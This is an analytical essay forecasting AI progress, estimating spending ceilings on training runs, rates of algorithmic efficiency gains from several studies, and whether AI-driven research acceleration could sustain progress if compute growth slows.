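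The prediction that training compute couldn't keep growing tenfold a year was right. It has since grown four- or fivefold a year, and a leading run in 2026 costs about one sixty-thousandth of American output. But compute still multiplied many times over at the slower rate, and AI kept improving. Predicting what growth rate will replace an unsustainable one is harder than showing that it can't last.

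Cotra's 2020 forecast of spending has held up better. She assumed that somebody would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached a cap of one per cent of the largest country's output. In early 2026, actual spending was about half what she had projected, but it has been growing much faster than she assumed and will pass her projection during 2027 if the recent pace continues.

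Ceilings based on what investors find believable have been the least reliable. Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, and Epoch AI cites the disbelief he met as an example of investors' limits. By June 2026 Goldman Sachs expected the world to invest about $7.6 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2026 and 2031, according to Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026). The sum no longer seems absurd, although it would come from many companies over six years rather than from one fundraising campaign.

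### How many tenfold increases remain

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a spending cap of 0.1 per cent of output is $120 billion, 1 per cent is $1.2 trillion and 3 per cent is $3.6 trillion. The number of tenfold increases left is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the cap to present spending. It depends on whether the cap applies to one training run, which now costs about $500 million, or to all AI investment, which is now about $1 trillion.

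| Cap | One run takes the whole cap | All AI investment | One run takes 7% of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% ($120 billion) | 2.4 | already passed | already passed |
| 1% ($1.2 trillion) | 3.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 3% ($3.6 trillion) | 3.9 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The second column overstates the room for growth, because a training run can't take 1 per cent of world output while all AI investment together takes 0.9 per cent. The third column shows hardly any room, but training runs could still grow by taking a larger share of total AI investment.

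The last column combines the two. Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 study that the leading company might own a third of American AI data-centre capacity and use 80 per cent of it for one run, or about 26 per cent of the American total. If one company could use the same share of the whole world's capacity, which is a generous assumption, a 100-day run would use about 7 per cent of the world's computing for a year. The largest run could then cost $84 billion if total investment were capped at 1 per cent of world output, or $252 billion if it were capped at 3 per cent. The higher figure is close to the $233 billion that Epoch AI derived from Cotra's rule.

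If spending on the largest runs keeps growing 3.65-fold a year from $500 million in early 2026, it reaches $84 billion in early 2030. Tripling that cap to $252 billion would allow about ten more months of growth. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations now and 1.4 times as many each year, the $84 billion run would use about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. That is slightly more than Epoch AI thought power and chips would allow by then, so money and physical supply would run short at about the same time.

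The share of AI investment that goes to one training run is the most doubtful number here. It is now about 0.05 per cent, so 7 per cent would be a 140-fold increase, and the developer would have to take nearly all of its chips from customers and experiments for more than three months. If one run never gets more than 1 per cent, the largest run could cost at most $12 billion under the lower cap and $36 billion under the higher one. On the present trend, spending on the largest run would reach those limits in mid-2028 and the spring of 2029.

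## Measuring gains in algorithmic efficiency

If spending on the largest training runs levels off around the end of the decade, AI can keep improving quickly only if developers get more out of the same compute. Published estimates of past gains range from 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year. Some of that spread is noise, but much of it is because researchers measure different things.

### Fixing the ability and comparing the compute

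To measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a level of ability, find how much training compute it took in two different years, and divide the earlier figure by the later one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a simple case. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700. Over seven years, that works out at

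700^(1/7) ≈ 2.55

so each year the same result took about two-fifths of the compute of the year before.

The measured gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on which ability is chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months. An easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because the early methods could have reached it with slightly more compute. With a very hard target, nearly all the credit goes to algorithms, because the early methods might never have reached it with any amount of compute.

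The word "algorithmic" is also misleading, because these studies usually count cleaner training data as well as better designs and training methods. Some estimates include later stages such as reinforcement learning, and some include distillation, which can produce enormous apparent savings. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the ability of the larger BERT while using 3 per cent of its training compute. But that 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have been made.

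### Where the different rates come from

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, amounts of training text and scores at predicting two standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law with time added to it:

loss = *a*/(*N*e^(*gt*))^α + *b*/(*D*e^(*ht*))^β

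As before, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, while *t* is the time in years. Better methods make each parameter more effective at rate *g* and each token more effective at rate *h*. Since compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e^(*g* + *h*) a year. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3), equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year (1.8 to 6.3).

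This method attributes to the passage of time any improvement that model size and training text don't explain. Compute and algorithms improved together over those years, so their effects can't be cleanly separated in the data. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, acknowledges in the Epoch AI article that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. When the researchers compared particular pairs of models, they attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to more compute and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms.

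A year later Ho used a broader measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale, the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is what compute contributes and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share the same methods. *k* averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

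That sixfold figure is based on 12 Llama models. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain a year and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20-fold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to 50-fold. Llama 3.1 gives the highest figure because its larger versions outperformed its smaller ones by the least. When extra compute adds less ability, more of it is needed to match any given improvement in algorithms. A high rate of algorithmic progress can therefore be partly a sign that scaling has become less useful.

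The highest estimates come from a simpler method. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher (2025) set a series of thresholds on the Artificial Analysis index of AI ability. For each threshold, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a trend line to their compute. The compute needed to reach a threshold fell 16-fold a year on the median trend line and 57-fold on a weighted average, which Scher rounds to 60.

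The individual trend lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some contain only two or three models. In February 2025, for example, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in Scher's data to pass one threshold, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with far less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a great deal of compute, not because algorithms had improved tenfold in a week. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model explained the whole result, but when Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold a year and the average fell only to 44-fold. The critic conceded the point and predicted that the compute needed to reach one high threshold would fall about 13-fold over a year. Scher's own forecast, after allowing for other studies, is 20-fold.

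*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), relies on experiments instead of historical records. The team trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. For small models, all the innovations since 2012 together reduced the compute needed by less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. For models on the scale of 2023's, the team extrapolated a 3,360-fold reduction, or 2.1-fold a year. Other papers that cite the work give 2.2-fold or 2.5-fold a year for large models. Modest changes to one slope in the extrapolation move the result between about 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold a year, a range that includes all three large-model figures.

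In the Epoch AI article, Ho's latest estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across all training, including reinforcement learning. This is a judgement based on the other studies, and Ho warns that it might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small models | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.5 | not given |
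| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, large models | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Test scores of leading models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher | Catching up with an existing ability | 16–60 | 2–200 |

Some of the disagreement between these figures is expected, because methods that count more sources of improvement give higher rates. The ranges also overlap, and a true rate of about threefold a year would fit four of the six. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a similar guess of about fourfold a year, made in 2025 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who can see his own company's figures.

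### Reaching a known ability and reaching a new one

Scher's rates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls once somebody has reached it, which Scher calls catch-up progress. They don't show whether a spending ceiling would stop developers from reaching an ability for the first time, and no model can yet replace a remote worker or multiply a worker's output tenfold.

Suppose that a model able to replace a remote worker would take 10²⁸ operations to train with today's methods, about a hundred times the largest runs of early 2026. If catch-up progress is 60-fold a year, then a year after that model appears a rival could match it with less than 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which many companies could afford. But the first developer would still have to pay for the original run. If nobody can afford 10²⁸ operations, developers have to wait until methods improve a hundredfold without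 a better model to copy. At threefold a year, that takes more than four years.

Distillation accounts for some of the difference. If a large model costs $100 million to train and a distilled copy costs $3 million, the second company to reach that ability spends 97 per cent less than the first. As Epoch AI points out, distillation makes existing abilities cheaper but does not enable the largest affordable training run to exceed them. Companies that follow the leader also know that the goal is possible, and often know roughly how the leader reached it.

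Some of the catch-up is a switch from training compute to inference compute. Scher compared two models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasoned at length before answering and used so many more tokens that it cost more to run. An employer who uses it heavily could pay more overall, even though its developer paid much less to train it.

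Scher objects to leaving out distilled models, because developers will always use existing models to train new ones. The objection is fair, and it also applies to leading developers, who use their best models to write training data for the next. Some of the catch-up rate must therefore carry over to new abilities, but nobody has measured how much. Measuring it directly would require training a very large model with old methods to see how much compute those methods would have needed. Researchers extrapolate from small models instead.

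### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The frozen-budget example at the start assumed that an algorithmic improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale. The MIT team found that this assumption is roughly true for most innovations but badly wrong for the most important one.

Until about 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer, which nearly all language models now use, processes a whole passage at once. When the team trained both at several sizes, the loss above the floor fell in proportion to *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM and *C*^−0.093 for the transformer, where *C* is training compute. The LSTM's compute therefore has to grow as the 1.39th power of the transformer's to reach the same loss (0.093/0.067 ≈ 1.39). Each time the transformer's compute rises tenfold, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the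 transformer's grows about 2.4-fold. That ratio was about 8 at one level of loss in the experiments and 29 at a lower one, and the team estimates that it was 77 at the scale of 2017's training runs.

The balance between model size and the amount of training text also matters more in larger runs. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on this balance. Under the MIT team's formula, the correction gives a 3.7-fold saving for a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations and about a 130-fold saving for a run of 10²⁶. Developers no longer follow the earlier advice, so the correction offers no further saving on their next run.

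The 3,360-fold total for large models breaks down into three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with the transformer
- 3.7 from rebalancing model size and text
- 2.6 from everything else the team included, such as better activation functions and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. The many smaller innovations added surprisingly little, partly because they overlap. In the small models, the separate savings, including the transformer's, would multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

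An invention like the transformer can make algorithms appear to improve for years after people have stopped improving them. The MIT team imagined developers who keep using one modern design while their compute grows at the historical rate. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise when measured against an ordinary transformer.

A developer whose training runs have stopped growing no longer gets that 63 per cent annual gain, which compounds to about 19-fold over the six years from 2017 to 2023. Dividing the 3,360-fold total by 19 leaves a gain of roughly 180-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year, that came from new methods at the time developers adopted them. Most of the 180-fold is the transformer's initial 77-fold jump. Both the total and the division are rough, but they suggest that substituting algorithms for compute depends heavily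 on occasional large discoveries.

A developer with a frozen budget can still gain from new scale-dependent methods. If it can afford 10²⁶ operations a run, it gets the full benefit that any discovery brings at that scale, and misses only the extra benefit of larger runs. Small companies are worse off because some of the best methods may hardly help at the scale they can afford. The MIT team estimates that, for a run of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware.

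The extrapolation is the weakest part of this evidence. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and no run used more than about 10¹⁸ operations, so the 2023 figures assume at least 10,000 times more compute than any run used. The team also had little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to guide it, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The evidence strongly supports the claim that some gains grow with scale, but not the estimates of how large those gains are at the frontier.

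### How much of it is better data

Scale-dependent methods can't explain all of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its article without much growth in training compute, which one wouldn't expect if the gains came mainly from larger runs. Changes in model design don't seem sufficient either. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two networks are recognisably similar.

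In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of the missing improvement comes from training data. Early models learned from whatever text their developers could scrape from the web. Developers now filter that text heavily, add text written by other models, and choose material that resembles the tasks they want the model to do. Millidge accepts that new designs and training procedures have recently begun to contribute more.

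Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by measuring improvements in model design and data separately. They compared the gain from switching from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a modern open model, to the gain from switching from GPT-2's training data (roughly 9 billion tokens of web pages) to a large, carefully filtered dataset from 2025. Better data contributed more, but they call it naive to conclude that work on model design hardly mattered.

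Evidence also suggests that better data has a limited effect. In a large comparison cited by the MIT team, most older collections of web text differed in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three. The makers of one newer collection claimed a tenfold gain, which is still far less than a millionfold. Text written by a stronger model could add much more, but training on it is a form of distillation, which works best for catching up with stronger models.

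Whether efficiency gains come from data or design affects what a developer can do with a fixed compute budget. None of these studies shows that better data helps only in ever-larger runs, so it is a promising substitute for more compute. But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. When data replaces compute, some of the money saved on chips is spent on data instead, and the published efficiency rates don't include that cost.

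### How long a hundredfold gain takes

A hundredfold increase in compute would raise the cost of a leading training run from about $500 million to $50 billion at early-2026 prices. If algorithmic efficiency multiplies by *r* each year, better algorithms alone would produce the same gain as that extra compute after ln 100 / ln *r* years, provided the rate holds while compute stays constant.

| Yearly gain | Gain after four years | Years to a hundredfold gain |
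|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 11.4 |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 81-fold | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 10,000-fold | 2.0 |

If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, two years of research would replace the whole hundredfold increase in compute, so a spending ceiling would hardly matter. If efficiency only doubled each year, a developer that stopped increasing its compute in 2029 would have to wait until the mid-2030s for the same gain.

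The evidence for pretraining supports a two- to threefold annual gain in the efficiency of reaching new abilities. Later training probably raises that rate, but mostly through irregular discoveries. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gave the same improvement on some science and mathematics tests as about ten times the training compute, though they also cost more to run. One such discovery every three years would multiply efficiency by about 2.2 a year, raising a threefold annual gain to 6.5-fold and cutting the wait for a hundredfold gain to about two and a half years. Nobody knows whether discoveries of that size will keep coming. A tenfold annual gain is possible, but a forecast shouldn't depend on it.

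Ho and colleagues (2025) express the same trade-off in terms of model ability. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, almost exactly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that better algorithms and data would still have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute had stayed fixed. At 0.3 units a year, a gain of 0.55 units would take nearly two years instead of one.

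## Judging whether efficiency gains continue when compute slows

Ho and colleagues' figure of 0.3 units a year with training compute fixed holds only if researchers keep finding improvements at the old pace. They may not, because they find most improvements by running experiments, which need chips. If a spending ceiling stops growth in all of a developer's compute, not just the compute used for final training runs, algorithmic progress may slow at the same time.

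### Where research compute goes

Developers use far more compute to work out how to train a model than to train it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took only about a tenth of that. The most expensive run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of every range, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The $5 billion is uncertain because it is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

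Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest paid for experiments, but also for synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The shares measure money rather than operations, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

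If the OpenAI split is typical, a developer with a fixed total of compute can't do much to protect its experiments, because final training runs use only 10 per cent of it. Giving up those runs altogether would free enough compute for only 11 per cent more of everything else. Doubling their share to 20 per cent would also cut the rest by only 11 per cent.

GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included. GPT-5 therefore may not show that algorithms can improve without more compute. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

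### The ideas-production equation

Economists often model research with an equation in which progress depends on how much effort goes in and how much people have already found. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for AI as

yearly improvement in *A* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *F* is research effort and θ is a constant. λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work. φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because people find the easy improvements first. Efficiency then keeps growing at a steady rate only if effort does too, and in the long run its growth rate is λ/(1 − φ) times that of effort.

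*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this ratio the return to research and puts it at about 1, since efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Suppose research inputs then stop growing. The last two columns of the table both have a return of 1, so both fit the past growth.

| Time since effort stopped growing | If effort had kept tripling | φ = 0.5, λ = 0.5 | φ = 0, λ = 1 |
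|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 4.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 4 years | 81-fold | 10-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Time to a hundredfold gain | 4 years | 16 years | 90 years |

Efficiency still more than doubles in the first year, so a slowdown might be hard to notice at first. After four years, the developer is far behind where it would have been. We can't tell from past growth rates which column is more accurate, because they determine only the ratio and not φ itself.

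It is an extreme assumption that research effort would stop growing, because chips would keep getting cheaper and developers could still add researchers. How much the added researchers would help depends on whether they can do without some of the experiments.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace compute in research. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for missing compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models. If it is below 1, adding researchers without more compute eventually stops helping. Kording and Marinescu's formula for physical and intelligence work has the same form and the same kind of plateau. If compute and labour start out equally important, an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort when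 σ is 0.5, but could raise it 32-fold when σ is 0.83.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on headcount, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024. Chips got much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

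By this method σ is 2.58, so researchers could readily replace compute. But a larger final model may need larger experiments, because a technique that works in a small model can fail in a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

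Neither number deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The worst problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, that assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. The regression then mostly measures how headcount varied with prices at a given level of training compute, which is weak evidence about experiments. Still, if the first version were right, adding training compute shouldn't have changed its result, but the result changed completely.

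Under the second version, a compute slowdown would also hurt efficiency gains less than it might seem. If compute for final runs and compute for experiments have grown at the same rate, the number of large experiments a developer can run has stayed about the same, yet algorithms kept improving. If final runs then stop growing while chips get 1.4 times cheaper each year, the number of large experiments the developer can afford grows by a factor of 1.4 each year.

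Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought whose summary of this debate Whitfill and Wu cite, doubts that compute is a hard limit. He accepts that the simplest bottleneck argument fits the historical record badly. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, so if the two were useful only in a fixed proportion, one of them would be worthless by now, but companies still pay a great deal for both.

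Davidson concedes that this argument does not refute the version with large experiments, because the number of such experiments has changed much less. The best argument against that version is a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's chips but whose staff think ten times more slowly. If large experiments and labour had to go together, this company would have more compute than it could use, and extra chips would be worthless to it. That is hard to believe, since it could at least use them to search automatically through many model designs. Davidson doesn't consider this conclusive. He also takes seriously the possibility that some experiments have to wait for the results of others, which would limit progress however many researchers there were. He doubts that this would stop progress, though, because no other science seems to have reached a point where more research was useless.

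A compute shortage would also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that many past discoveries favoured large training runs because developers expected their runs to keep growing. Developers who expected the shortage to last years would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

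### When AI does the research

AI could increase the supply of research labour much faster than hiring can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. AI labour could keep growing even on a fixed stock of chips. If a model can do research, and a better algorithm lets the same chips run three times as many copies of it, the developer has three times as many AI researchers to look for the next improvement.

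*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to speed up with no growth in human staff or compute. The condition is

return to research × *e* × *c* > 1

where *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *c* is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. With a return of 1 and *c* at 6.5, *e* has to exceed 0.15. Each additional index point must therefore make research about 15 per cent more productive.

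A more intuitive calculation gives the same number. If efficiency triples in a year, the index rises by about seven points. Research effort also had to triple to achieve that, so each point took roughly 15 per cent more effort. If each point in turn raises research effort by 15 per cent, the loop can sustain itself without outside input.

The threshold therefore depends on how many points a year better algorithms contribute. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.3 units a year is also equivalent to about seven points, but their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units would put the threshold between 10 and nearly 50 per cent.

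To estimate the actual gain, the paper starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, Anthropic's staff had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

The paper calls this calculation very rough and says the fourfold figure is probably too high. People are bad at estimating their own productivity, and labour is only one input to research. A study it cites found that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a fourfold gain in their productivity counts for a third of research effort, the estimate falls from 9 to about 3 per cent per point. The estimate could also be too low, because it is an average over 16 points and hides any recent increase.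 Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Better at research, but not at other jobs

Even if AI could keep its own development going, it might not get better at everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for self-improvement to continue, and many of them are easy for a computer to check. AI could therefore get much better at research, programming and mathematics while making slow progress towards replacing an accountant.

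Research progress might be uneven in the same way. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two training processes that use equal amounts of compute, it can at most halve the total compute. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better programming can at most double its speed. The paper therefore predicts growth spurts, in which AI quickly exhausts one kind of improvement and progress then slows again.

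In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, METR found that AI agents made their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Further gains from human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The contest covers only one kind of research, and its very clear goal ought to suit AI.

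### What the laboratories have measured

Developers have published several figures on how much AI helps their own research, and METR has collected others.

| What changed | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8-fold higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024 |
| How often Claude made a better research decision than a person | Anthropic | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview |
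| Share of research compute spent on running coding models | OpenAI | 100-fold increase in six months |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gain | METR | 1.4-fold to 2-fold |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own gain, October 2026 | Informal company polls, reported by METR | About 12-fold |
| Rate of improvement in Anthropic's models | METR, with Anthropic's data | 1.9-fold faster than before October 2025 |

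The eightfold increase in code output probably exaggerates progress. A reader of an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that if coding took half of an engineer's time and the rest of the job couldn't be skipped or sped up, code output could at most double. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that much of the extra code, like many of the extra pull requests, serves lower-priority ideas. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that its researchers now find coding models worth much more compute than before, but the starting share may have been tiny.

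Staff estimates are weaker evidence still. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that automated research did not yet pose a serious risk, and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about it. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

The last row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the best outside study so far. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and published its report on 5 November. The 1.9-fold figure is based on scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and has a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't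 the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

This effect is bigger than many specialists expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year. By simple extrapolation, thezvi adds, AI could be fully in charge of its own improvement in less than a year. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and wasn't confident in that conclusion.

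Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence would have helped others go faster. Globaia adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and making its models more capable. Like Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's favours tasks that a computer can check, so it may show narrow progress better than broad progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster.

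The study has a more basic limitation for forecasting a compute slowdown, which is that Anthropic's compute was growing very quickly throughout. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but the acceleration might not have happened without so many new chips for experiments and for running AI researchers.

### When revenue pays for more compute

Better AI can also speed up its own development by generating revenue to buy more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that this feedback loop adds to the one in which better AI speeds up research, so the two together can sustain an acceleration when neither could alone.

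The revenue loop is clearly operating. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But investors have paid for much of this spending in advance, so revenue isn't its only driver.

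The supply of chips is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading developers can increase their compute faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, Epoch AI points out, the whole industry would have to build faster to sustain their growth.

So the revenue loop is a reason to expect the slowdown to come later, but it doesn't speed up research once the slowdown has arrived. It works by paying for more compute, which the developer can no longer get.

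### Efficiency growth after a slowdown

The research loop could still help at that point, even if it is too weak to sustain itself. Let *x* be its strength, with 1 as the threshold for self-sustaining progress. With a return to research of 1, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually settles at

(growth rate of staff and experimental compute + *x* × growth rate of training compute) / (1 − *x*)

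with all rates in logarithms. The table compares recent conditions, in which research inputs triple each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, with a slowdown in which both grow only 1.4-fold.

| Research gain per index point | Efficiency growth per year, recent conditions | Efficiency growth per year, after a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3% | 5.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 6% | 15-fold | 2.1-fold |
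| 9% | 82-fold | 3.3-fold |

If the 9 per cent estimate is right, efficiency will keep tripling each year after compute slows, but it is also now heading for 82-fold growth a year, far above any estimate of progress towards new abilities. This doesn't rule out 9 per cent, because the loop takes time to reach its full effect, but a gain of 3 to 6 per cent fits the evidence better and is also consistent with METR's finding of some acceleration.

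The last column assumes that AI researchers stay as useful when experiments become scarce. If they don't, the result moves back towards the first row. Efficiency would then probably grow 1.4-fold to 2-fold a year after a slowdown, and a hundredfold gain would take 7 to 14 years, compared with four at threefold growth. The main reason this estimate could be too pessimistic is that AI may become much better at research before compute slows, which would raise the research gain per index point above any average over the past two years.

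## Combining the estimates into a forecast

A forecaster who has settled on a threshold still has to guess how much more effective compute AI needs to reach it. If training compute multiplies by *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by *r*, a gain of *G* takes

ln *G* / (ln *c* + ln *r*) years

A thousandfold gain from compute and efficiency combined takes 2.6 years if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. If spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as hardware improves, about 1.37-fold a year, and the gain takes 4.9 years even if efficiency still triples annually. If the shortage of compute also slows research, so that efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, it takes 9.6 years.

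| Gain the threshold requires | No slowdown | Spending flat | Spending flat, algorithms slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 years | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 100-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.4 years |
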